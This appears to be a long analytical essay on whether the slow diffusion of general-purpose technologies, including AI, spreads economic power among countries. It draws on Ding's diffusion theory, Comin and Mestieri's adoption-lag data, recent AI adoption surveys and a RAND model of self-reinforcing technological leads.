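By the late nineteenth century Germany had the world's best chemists, and its companies made about 90 per cent of all synthetic dyes. Some of the most talented American students went to German universities for doctorates in chemistry. If dominating a new science-based industry were enough to make a country the economic leader, Germany would have replaced Britain.

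The United States, rather than Germany, replaced Britain as the leading power. Ding says that Germany never passed Britain in total factor productivity, although German industry had become slightly larger than British industry by 1913. American universities such as MIT, which started a course in chemical engineering in 1888, taught general processes like crystallisation that engineers could apply in any factory. Graduates took these methods into petroleum refining, food preservation and other industries, most of them unrelated to dyes.

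Machine tools spread in a similar way. Milling machines and turret lathes can cut metal parts so nearly alike that workers can assemble them without filing each one to fit. American gunmakers were early users of such machines, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and an improvement made for one industry often helped the next. In the 1850s the British government bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield, but many other British manufacturers were slow to follow. This is perhaps Ding's best evidence, because Britain had bought the technology and put it to work, yet still lost ground because it didn't use it more widely.

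Electricity is the usual example of a delayed effect, and Ding used it on ECIPE's podcast to show how much factories had to reorganise. In early factories, one large steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Manufacturers first used each electric motor to drive a group of machines and left most of the factory unchanged. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, but they had to redesign the building and people's jobs to do so.

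Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1919. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, about four decades after the power station opened.

The United States had passed Britain by then, so electrification can't be the main reason it took the lead. Likewise, steam can't be the main reason Britain became the leader. Both technologies raised productivity most in a country that was already ahead. This fits Ding's claim about long delays, but it weakens the familiar story that steam put Britain in the lead and electricity did the same for the United States.

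#### The best case for the multipolar view

This period offers the strongest support for the idea that slow change spreads power. Britain's lead shrank while Germany and the United States industrialised, partly with British machines and capital. The British could not keep their knowledge to themselves and were often happy to sell it. Japan began to industrialise after 1868 and defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

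Bairoch's estimates of shares in world manufacturing show how far this went. The last column gives the effective number of powers. To calculate it, we scale the six countries' shares to add up to one, then divide 1 by the sum of their squares. The result would be 6 if all six had equal shares and 1 if one of them made everything.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | Russia | France | Japan | Effective number |
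|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 4.4 |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 6.8% | 2.4% | 4.5 |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 2.7% | 3.9 |
| 1928 | 9.9% | 39.3% | 11.6% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 3.1 |

The evidence up to 1900 fits the multipolar view. The leader's margin over the second country fell from 56 per cent to 28 per cent, and the effective number of powers rose a little. But the same slow spread of technology that eroded Britain's lead then made the United States a bigger leader than Britain had been. By 1913 the United States manufactured more than twice as much as Germany, and its share of world manufacturing was well above Britain's in 1880.

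Population growth and war complicate this reading. American output rose partly because the population grew about two and a half times between 1870 and 1913. The First World War damaged Europe's economies, which accounts for some of the concentration in 1928.

Industrial output also wasn't the same as power in 1914. The United States had an army of only about 100,000 men, while Germany could fight Britain, France and Russia at once for years. Ding's measure identifies the country that eventually came first, but a second or third country can be strong enough to make the world multipolar without leading in productivity. Germany is the obvious example, and his theory explains little about it.

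### Japan and computers, 1960–2000

In the 1980s, American officials feared that Japan would become the leading economic power (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japanese companies were ahead in consumer electronics and sold about half of the world's computer chips by the end of the decade. Leading-sector theory again implied that a new leader would emerge, but this time the United States kept its lead.

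Ding attributes this to the slow spread of computers through the rest of the Japanese economy. American shops, banks and offices used them more widely, and the gap grew in the 1990s. The United States also had many more computer scientists and software engineers. Computers were slow to raise productivity in the United States too. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995.

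That date is a problem for Ding's explanation because Japan's stock and property bubble burst in 1990 and 1991, and its growth had collapsed several years before the American boom began. Slow computerisation may explain why Japan failed to recover its lost ground, but it probably doesn't explain why Japan stopped gaining on the United States.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate about Ding's book in the journal Asia Policy, David Kang offers a different account of Japan. He blames complacency and the government's failure to carry out economic reforms. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3 per cent a year, it would have ended up almost five trillion dollars larger. Kang finds that gap more telling than any difference in how technology spread.

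This case gives mixed evidence on whether slow adoption leads to a multipolar world. Between 1960 and the early 1990s, Japan's output per person rose from about a third of the American level to about 85 per cent, largely because Japanese firms learned from foreign ones. This shows that a follower can come very close to the leader by copying. But Japan never closed the remaining gap, and after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States had no rival of comparable strength.

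### Engineers and the statistical test

Ding argues that the successful countries all had "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that give many people the engineering skills a particular technology needs, and that the brilliance of the best inventors matters less. Skill infrastructure has taken a different form with each technology, from British evening lectures to American engineering schools and later computer science degrees.

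Training matters because a general-purpose technology usually has to be adapted before it is useful to a new industry. Somebody has to fit a motor to a printing press, or a database to a hospital, thousands of times in different places. Once schools teach how to do this in a standard course, a firm can hire an average graduate to do the work.

Three historical cases can't establish a general rule, so Ding also ran a statistical test on a much larger group of countries. He found that countries with more capacity to teach software engineering used computers more widely. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the Asia Policy reviewers, value this test as a check on whether his argument holds beyond the great powers.

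However, the test covers only the theory's link from skills to adoption. The link from adoption to world leadership still rests on the historical cases. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a country that uses many computers has good reason to open more computing departments.

Wei and Solingen also want Ding to specify in advance what effective skill infrastructure looks like, because the idea otherwise risks the same circular reasoning as Horowitz's organisational capital. Ding concedes he doesn't specify a precise design, but says its function has stayed constant.

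### Hindsight, politics and the size of China

Drezner finds the theory persuasive about the past but of limited use for the future. In 1880 it was not obvious that machine tools would matter more than dyes, and today someone could argue that green energy will have wider uses than AI. Ding replies that one can estimate early how widely a technology will be used. Sergio Petralia, for example, looks at patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many classes of technology they belong to.

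That would help with new technologies, but the objection also applies to the old ones. In his thesis, Ding considers iron, steam power and the factory system as candidates for the general-purpose technology behind Britain's rise. With only three periods and several candidates in each, a historian has some freedom to pick the ones that fit the theory. The argument is stronger for AI, because hardly anyone doubts that its uses are general.

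Drezner also calls the book "devoid of politics." Spreading a technology creates losers, who may stop it. Wei and Solingen give American efforts to block renewable energy as an example of a political barrier. They add that a theory about domestic schools leaves out foreign suppliers, who can cut off a country that depends on them. Ding accepts that politics deserves more study. He suggests that policies for spreading a technology are hard to pass because they bring small benefits to many people, whereas support for a favoured industry brings large benefits to a few. He also wonders whether decentralised countries respond faster when the skills in demand change.

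Ding's theory leaves out politics, which matters most for polarity when a government sees that it is falling behind. That government can copy its rival's schools, restrict trade or go to war, and the theory doesn't predict which it will do. Drezner points out that if Ding is right, the outcome may be settled decades before anyone can see it, which is longer than most politicians plan ahead. Ding answers that leaders can at least avoid doing harm, for example by not turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

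Kang's main objection is that Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher output per person to build an equally large economy. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the US output per person. Kang therefore thinks that China is likely to catch up, even though Japan never was.

Ding replies that a large population also has to be fed, policed and looked after, so power depends on both economic size and efficiency. By his figures, Japan's economy peaked at 71 per cent of America's and its output per person at around 85 per cent, whereas China's economy is now around 65 per cent of America's and China is much further behind in productivity. He concludes that China still has further to go than Japan did at its peak.

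The two figures for Japan, an economy 71 per cent as large as America's and output per person at 85 per cent of the American level, can't both use the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so an economy 71 per cent as large would mean higher output per person than America's. The 71 per cent fits market exchange rates, and the 85 per cent fits prices adjusted for the cost of living. At adjusted prices, Japan's economy peaked at a little over 40 per cent of the size of America's. China's economy is roughly 30 per cent larger than America's on that basis, and its output per person is a little under a third of the American level.

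One of the measures Ding recommends multiplies GDP by GDP per person. Adjusted for purchasing power, it gives Japan at its peak about 36 per cent of the American score, and China today about 40 per cent. China scores far lower at market exchange rates, but those rates understate what a government can get for its money at home, where it pays its soldiers and buys most of its weapons. Ding is right that China remains much less productive than the United States, but the comparison doesn't show that it is further behind than Japan was.

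### Who is spreading AI faster?

Ding applied his theory to AI and concluded that the United States is better placed than China. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), he said China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower when judged by its ability to spread innovations. In 2025 he told ECIPE that 159 American universities met a low minimum standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 Chinese ones. American companies and universities also publish more AI research together than their Chinese counterparts do.

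Ding was more cautious about the effects of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight models attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he said that it was too early to tell whether China would adopt AI at scale, and that many Chinese companies still didn't use cloud computing, which makes AI models much easier to build into a business.

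The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and its figures are good enough to follow over time, with one interruption. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024 (Fortune, *How many companies are using AI, really?*, 2024). It was roughly 9 per cent by the middle of 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026) and about 18 per cent at the end of 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026).

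Much of the last jump may come from a change in the survey's wording. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked about AI used to produce goods or services. Since then it has asked about AI used in any business function, including marketing and accounts. Growth looks slow under the new wording. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows the share staying between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026.

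Large firms use AI more, so the share of firms using it is higher when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts this weighted share at 32 per cent. In Allen's comparison of surveys, about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably work for employers that have not adopted AI.

None of these figures measures how intensively firms use AI, which is what Ding cares about most. A firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI. Similarly, a factory with a single electric motor still ran mostly on steam. Ding told ECIPE that he didn't expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI first.

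China has no regular public survey of the same kind, so one has to piece the comparison together from measures that each cover a part of it:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, SAS survey, 2024 | 65% | 83% |
| Organisations that had fully implemented it, same survey | 24% | 19% |
| Python functions written by AI, end of 2024 | About 30% | About 12% |
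| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |

SAS, an American software company, asked managers about their own organisations. Its figures are far above the Census Bureau's because it did not try to represent small firms. The first two rows still show that more of the Chinese organisations had started, but more of the American ones had finished. This fits Ding's warning about announcements. He called Chinese hospitals' claims to have integrated DeepSeek a publicity stunt.

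The figures for programming come from *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which used a trained classifier to detect AI-written code on the website GitHub. The United States was clearly ahead, but its lead over several other countries was modest and shrinking. The figures also predate DeepSeek's breakthrough. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so Chinese programmers had less AI available to them in 2024 than they do now. Many of them also publish their code on sites other than GitHub.

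However, China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots are not AI in the modern sense, but a country that can reorganise so many factories around new equipment doesn't seem to have a general problem with spreading technology. Its weakness appears to be in software and office work.

The Chinese government has also adopted something close to Ding's advice. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and local governments to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and administration. It set targets of more than 70 per cent use of new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A follower of leading-sector thinking would have suggested concentrating on AI companies instead.

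Targets like these are easy to meet on paper. A new phone with a built-in assistant may count as an intelligent device even if its owner never uses the assistant, and local officials have reason to report success. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asked about Ding's evidence: "What counts as successful uptake, and according to whose metrics?" The question applies even more when a government evaluates its own policy.

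The count of universities is also weaker evidence than it was. It leaves out how many engineers each university trains. More than 500 Chinese universities have also opened AI degree courses since 2019, though many would not meet Ding's standard. AI may also change which skills firms need. If an AI system can write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, the hospital needs fewer engineers of its own. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own spread in this way, which neither steam engines nor electric motors could do.

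Ding's judgement seems plausible for services and software, where most Americans work, but doubtful for manufacturing. If both countries adopt AI widely in the areas they are good at, the likely result is a bipolar world, with two economies well ahead of everyone else.

Europe probably matters more than either of them for a multipolar outcome. Ding thinks it can compete without technology giants of its own if it adopts AI intensively. About 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier, according to Eurostat. In Denmark the share was about 42 per cent. Adopting AI could make Europe more productive while it rents most of the technology from American companies, but Ding acknowledges that Europe has to weigh those gains against its worries about relying on the United States.

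## Why technology reached poor countries while incomes diverged

Only a handful of industrial countries competed over who could use new machines best. In 1820 the average income per person in the West was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times the average elsewhere. Historians call this the Great Divergence. It happened even though steamships, telephones, tractors and computers eventually reached nearly every country, which is evidence against the expectation that the spread of a technology will narrow the gaps between countries.

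*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates how much of the divergence comes from the way technology spread, using records of 25 major technologies in 139 countries, from the cotton-spinning machines of 1779 to the internet. Its "Western" group has 17 countries and includes Japan, Australia and New Zealand.

### Two numbers from one curve

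A graph of the number of telephone lines in a country, relative to the size of its economy, climbs steeply over time and then flattens. Comin and Mestieri found that these curves have much the same shape everywhere and differ mainly in position. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and the size of the shift gives the adoption lag. A curve that is still lower long after the technology arrived means the country uses it less, and the vertical distance gives the intensity of use.

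A country with few telephones may have started late or may simply not use them much, so the two can be hard to tell apart. The shape of the curve helps. Without its terms for income and general trends, the equation is roughly

log of use = intensity + b × log(years since the technology arrived)

A logarithm rises quickly at first and slowly later. A country five years into using telephones is on a steep part of the curve, while one 45 years in is on a much flatter part, so the steepness shows when each country began. After two centuries, a 40-year head start makes little difference to the curve's height, so any vertical gap that remains reflects a difference in intensity.

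The method also accounts for poor countries buying less of everything, so low intensity means that a country uses a technology less than expected for its income.

These estimates require data from the early, steep part of the curve, which many countries never recorded. Comin and Mestieri began with 1,841 country-technology pairs and kept 1,189. They dropped the rest because the estimated lag was too imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology well before anyone invented it. They also assumed that b is the same in every country. When they let it vary, they could not reject a common value in 94 per cent of cases.

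### Technology arrived sooner, but poor countries used it less

The average adoption lag was 42 years, but it varied enormously:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag | Use in the average country, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
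| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags fell everywhere, and they fell faster outside the West. On the paper's fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. A technology invented in 1983 took about 11 and 14 years, respectively. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 42 years to about three.

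But the gap in how intensively Western and non-Western countries used technologies widened. The same kind of trend puts non-Western use at 55 per cent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820, and at only 24 per cent for one invented in 1983.

Comin and Mestieri put average intensity over the whole period at 47 per cent of the Western level. They describe this as the figure for non-Western countries in their introduction, but as the figure for the average country in their results section. The second description fits their tables better. Western countries make up about a quarter of the sample and average 100 per cent by definition. Excluding them, the figure is about 36 per cent.

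The evidence for a steady decline in intensity is weaker than the evidence for shorter lags. In the table, most of the decline comes between ships and telephones, and intensity is higher for computers and mobile phones than for cars. Comin and Mestieri mention that the data could instead show a single break around 1860. They prefer the steady trend because it fits better, but the trend explains only 11 per cent of the variation. So there is good evidence that poor countries used twentieth-century technology less intensively than the early machines, but weaker evidence that intensity fell with each new technology.

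### How much of the divergence this explains

Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth. In the model, advances in the technological frontier raise incomes by 0.2 per cent a year before 1765 and by 2 per cent a year afterwards. The two groups of countries differ only in their lags and intensities, which Comin and Mestieri estimated from counts of spindles, ships and telephones and did not adjust to match the history of incomes.

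In the model, the ratio between Western and other incomes grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, about 75 per cent of the 3.9-fold increase in the paper's figures. The model's final ratio of 7.4 is close to the actual 7.2 partly by luck, because the model starts from a ratio of 2.5 in 1820, when the real one was 1.9.

The most useful simulations hold one thing still at a time:

| What happens in the simulation | Growth of the income ratio, 1820–2000 |
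|---|---|
| The frontier speeds up, while lags and intensities stay at their early levels | × 2.1 |
| Lags also shrink, while intensities stay put | Almost none |
| Intensities also diverge, while lags stay put | × 3.5 |
| Lags shrink and intensities diverge | × 2.95 |
| The same, but the frontier speeds up gradually over a century | × 3.1 |

In the first row, poor countries fall behind because growth in the leading economies speeds up, even though poor countries adopt technology no more slowly than before. A lag of L years produces an income ratio of e^(gL), where g is the annual growth rate. When incomes grew by 0.2 per cent a year, a lag of 42 years made the West only about 9 per cent richer, so for centuries the delay hardly mattered. At 2 per cent a year, the same lag makes the West 2.3 times as rich.

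In the full simulation, Western growth takes off around 1830 and growth elsewhere around 1870. By 1900 the ratio of Western incomes to those elsewhere has risen by 32 per cent, and differences in adoption lags account for half of that increase. The slow spread of industrial technology therefore concentrated income in the countries that got it first.

In the twentieth century, the long lags before new technologies reached poor countries had mostly gone. Shorter lags alone would have let poor countries grow faster than rich ones, and by 2000 the ratio of rich to poor countries' incomes would have been nearly back to its 1820 level. The ratio kept rising because poor countries used the new technologies much less. A country can get its first cars within a few years of everyone else and still have few cars, paved roads or mechanics fifty years later. Faster access didn't bring equal incomes, and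 there is little reason to think it would spread power by itself.

The last row of the table is a fairly direct test of whether gradual progress favours followers. When Comin and Mestieri replaced the sudden acceleration of 1765 with one that took a hundred years, the income ratio grew slightly more, which is the opposite of what would support the multipolar argument. Gradual acceleration delays modern growth everywhere, but most in countries that adopt late. The difference between 3.1 and 2.95 is small and probably a matter of timing, since both versions end with the same growth rate, lags and intensities.

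### What the estimates leave open

Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that they don't explain why intensity of use diverged. They found no evidence that newer technologies need more capital. The nineteenth century had both expensive technologies, such as railways, and cheap ones, such as spindles, and recent inventions are similarly mixed. It also didn't seem to matter whether a technology was general-purpose or made goods that countries can trade. Differences between countries don't readily explain the divergence either, because geography has stayed the same and, on their reading, the quality of institutions has become more similar.

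The intensity estimate captures anything that keeps a country from using a technology as much as its income would suggest. Bad roads, a shortage of engineers, import taxes and the effects of colonial rule would all show up as low intensity. So we can use the 75 per cent figure to identify the stage that went wrong, but not to work out what a government could have done about it.

Income per person is also a poor measure of power. Switzerland is rich but has never been a great power in modern times. The Soviet Union was a superpower even though its income per person was much lower than most of western Europe's. China's economy rivals America's in size despite much lower output per person.

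The paper's averages also obscure China's case. It mainly compares the average Western country with the average country elsewhere, but one country can catch up while its group falls behind. One follower the size of China matters more to the balance of power than the average of a hundred small ones. The paper also counts Japan as Western, so its followers exclude the best early example of a latecomer that became a great power.

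The rich countries were never a single power, and they fought two world wars against each other. Slow spread concentrated income in about 17 countries, which can leave the world multipolar at the top while most countries have very little influence. Whether slow spread leads to a multipolar world therefore depends on what "multipolar" means. The history of incomes is compatible with a world of several strong powers, but it is strong evidence against one where power is distributed fairly equally among all countries.

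### Who uses AI

Generative AI reached most countries with hardly any adoption lag, because anyone with an internet connection could open ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. If the twentieth-century pattern holds, countries should differ in how much their people use it.

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts with anonymous data that its own software collects, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a news report on the next edition. "North" and "South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

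| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) calls this a widening divide. The gap has widened in percentage points, but use has grown by about a quarter in both North and South, so the ratio between them has barely changed. The gap in percentage points probably matters more for incomes. If AI made every user 20 per cent more productive, the North would become about 2.4 per cent richer relative to the South at the adoption rates of the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.9 per cent at those of the first half of 2025. This effect is tiny compared with the sevenfold difference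 in income.

At the pace of the past year, the South would reach the North's early 2025 level of use in 2028, a lag of three to three and a half years. That is short by historical standards, but it assumes that use in the South doesn't level off first.

Much of the gap in AI use between North and South comes from unequal internet access. About 90 per cent of people in the North are online and 66 per cent in the South, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications. In early 2026, the share of people using AI was about 1.8 times as high in the North as in the South. Among people who are online, it was about 1.3 times as high, at roughly 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics they would need to use AI, such as electricity or an internet connection.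 It also finds that use drops sharply in countries with a GDP per person below $20,000.

Language is another obstacle, but one that AI companies can reduce. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages are scarce in training data, use AI less than their income and internet access would suggest. When models improve in a language, more of its speakers use them. Use rose by 43 per cent in South Korea and 34 per cent in Japan between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft links both increases to better Korean and Japanese in new models. Use in Laos grew by 31 per cent, so a language that is scarce in training data doesn't have to hold a country back for long.

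This is all weak evidence about national power. The United States, whose companies build the strongest models, ranked only 21st for AI use in Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026, with 33 per cent. The United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3 per cent, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). (The 70.1 per cent given by IT之家 is for the previous quarter.) Like the surveys of firms, Microsoft's estimates don't separate occasional use from heavy use, so they are closer to a count of people who have tried AI than to a measure of how much they use it.

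#### How much people use it

Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring intensity of use because it counts Claude conversations rather than users. A country's score is its share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population of the countries covered, so a score of 1 means average use. In 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Working-age people in Singapore used Claude 23 times as much, on average, as those in Nigeria, a far bigger difference than any between Microsoft's two groups.

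Income accounts for a good deal of this. Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent higher GDP per person tends to have a score 0.7 per cent higher. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person, so the poorer country would use it about twice as much relative to its income. Comin and Mestieri expected use to rise in step with income, so by their standard the Claude data don't yet show the low intensity of use that held poor countries back in the twentieth century.

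The index is not enough to conclude that AI has broken the pattern. Early users in poor countries tend to be programmers and other specialists, so their use is weak evidence of how the rest of the economy will adopt AI. The index also covers only Claude, so it misses people who use ChatGPT or run an open-weight model on their own machines, as well as China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

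The gap in AI use between countries appears to have widened slightly in more recent data. Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the highest Claude use per person had increased their share of the total from 45 per cent in its earlier samples to 48 per cent in February 2026, after adjusting for population. Within the United States, the states that use Claude least were still catching up, though more slowly than before. At the latest pace they would catch up in five to nine years, compared with two to five in the previous estimate. This difference makes sense if cheap internet, a common language and similar schools help people take up AI, because American states share these and countries often don't.

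Late starters may use AI less effectively even once they have access, because they have less experience with it. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, and about four after Anthropic allowed for differences in task, model and country. Some of that gap is probably selection, since people who got poor results will have stopped using Claude. Claude also judged the success of its own conversations. If the advantage does come from practice, late starters need time to learn as well as access, but six months is a much smaller handicap than the lack of a trained engineering profession.

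After Anthropic's January 2026 report, the Financial Times ran a headline saying that rich countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the report doesn't really support that claim. The objection seems right about data from a single date, because a link between income and use doesn't show that the gap in either is growing. The February data do show some widening, but only over a few months and for one product.

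Neither source measures what people achieve with AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that some countries are much better than others at turning the AI they can already use into higher output, new jobs or improved public services. The bank blames this difference on weaknesses in electricity supply, data, skills, management and institutions, and recommends cheap AI systems built for particular local tasks. Many of the same weaknesses could have kept intensity of use low for earlier technologies. The gap in access to AI is fairly small and steady, while the gap in heavy use is much larger and may be growing. We don't yet know how much either gap will affect incomes.

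### A second Great Divergence?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, examines whether AI, if it is as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, will again make some countries grow much faster than others. It reviews estimates of AI's effect on GDP and employment, treats them as uncertain, and compares countries on AI investment, model performance and adoption. It ends with what the Trump administration is doing to keep America in the lead.

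Of the paper's three kinds of evidence (investment, model performance and adoption), only adoption corresponds to what Comin and Mestieri think drove incomes apart. Investment and model performance show who is at the frontier. The United States leads by a wide margin in investment and a modest one in performance. But a country could lead in both and still be overtaken in income by one that uses AI more widely, which is roughly what Jeffrey Ding thinks happened to earlier industrial leaders.

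The White House also wants to establish "global dominance through technology exports", but successful exports would make a second Great Divergence smaller, because they shorten the buyers' adoption lag and may raise their incomes. They could still increase American power if the buyers came to depend on American chips and models. Incomes could then converge while control became more concentrated, and GDP data alone would not show that concentration.

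How far incomes diverge depends a great deal on whether poor countries merely start late or also benefit less. Suppose AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in rich countries for 20 years, after which growth returns to normal. The table shows how much this would add to the existing income ratio between rich and poor countries:

| Poor countries | Added to the income ratio after 20 years | After 25 years |
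|---|---|---|
| Start five years late, then gain as much | 8% | Nothing |
| Start on time, but gain half as much | 16% | 16% |
| Start five years late and gain half as much | 21% | 16% |

The five-year delay widens the income gap only temporarily, because the late starters are still gaining after the rich countries have finished. Using AI less intensively widens the gap more, and permanently unless poor countries later learn to use AI better. These numbers are invented, and the catch-up after a delay depends on the gains from AI eventually running out. If AI kept raising the growth rate indefinitely, even a constant delay would leave a permanent gap.

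A given delay widens the income gap much more when the transition is faster. If rich countries got the same total gain in two years instead of 20, a five-year delay would add 35 per cent to the income ratio before poor countries began to benefit, though poor countries would have the same gain by the seventh year. Defenders of the multipolar view are therefore right that a slow transition helps followers in this case. But their conclusion also depends on the delay staying short, followers using AI as intensively as leaders, and leaders not turning a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

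## When a lead feeds on itself

Being ahead can help a country get further ahead. If AI makes it richer, it can buy more computers, and if its companies serve more customers, they may learn to build better models. This can happen without a sudden jump in AI. But copying narrows the lead, so whether it lasts depends on which process is faster.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of the American research institute RAND puts both processes into one mathematical model. In the model, a leading bloc competes with a following bloc, and either can be a single country. Sytsma assumes that AI can do all human work and stays under its owners' control, so the results apply only if both are true.

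### Three gaps

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more work the leader uses AI for. The hardware gap, h, is the leader's advantage in chips, data centres and electricity. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means a twofold lead and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. Doubling a gap squares the lead, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold.

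The gaps change each year according to three equations:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if that is positive)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

In the last equation, y is the gap in income per person. If investment adjusts quickly, y is x + z when hardware is plentiful and x + h when it is scarce.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
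|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast copying closes the technology gap (if negative) or how fast the gap feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
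| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

With λx at −0.14, for example, copying alone would halve the technology gap in about five years.

Sytsma based the range for λz on how quickly smartphones spread, and the range for λh on how long companies take to build chip factories and data centres. β and ρ have no precedent, so Sytsma let them vary from no effect to a dominant one.

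Hardware counts as scarce when the leader's deployment lead is larger than its hardware lead. This definition is slightly odd because it compares two leads instead of comparing what a bloc needs with what it has, so two blocs with more chips than they could ever use might still count as short of hardware.

### The tipping point

Once the head starts have faded, the gaps either shrink or grow, and their size makes no difference to which. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader somehow keeps a technology lead of 1. Its deployment lead then settles at ρ divided by the size of λz. A deployment lead of 1 in turn supports a technology lead of β divided by the size of λx. Multiplying the two gives the effect of going once round the loop. If the result is more than one, each round makes the lead bigger than the last, and the gap grows. That is the same as

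βρ > λxλz

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. Better technology earns more, the income buys hardware, and the hardware lets the leader run more AI and learn from it. The gap then grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The μ on the right is there because extra hardware also raises income, which pays for still more hardware.

Both conditions have λx on the right-hand side. When technology spreads to the follower more slowly, λx is closer to zero and less feedback is needed to make the gap grow. If λx is positive, any feedback, however small, satisfies both conditions.

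Sytsma's "stable gap" illustration shows how much depends on this. It sets β to 0.2, μ to 0.05, and both λx and λh to −0.15, with hardware scarce. The second row of the table shows the same case with technology spreading at half the rate and everything else unchanged.

| | λx | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma's values | −0.15 | 0.010 | 0.015 | Halves in about 32 years |
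| Technology spreads half as fast | −0.075 | 0.010 | 0.0075 | Doubles in about 52 years |

The appendix to Sytsma's report lists two further conditions for a gap to close. Both versions meet them, so whether the gap closes depends only on this inequality. In this example too, slower investment only changes how long everything takes and doesn't move the tipping point.

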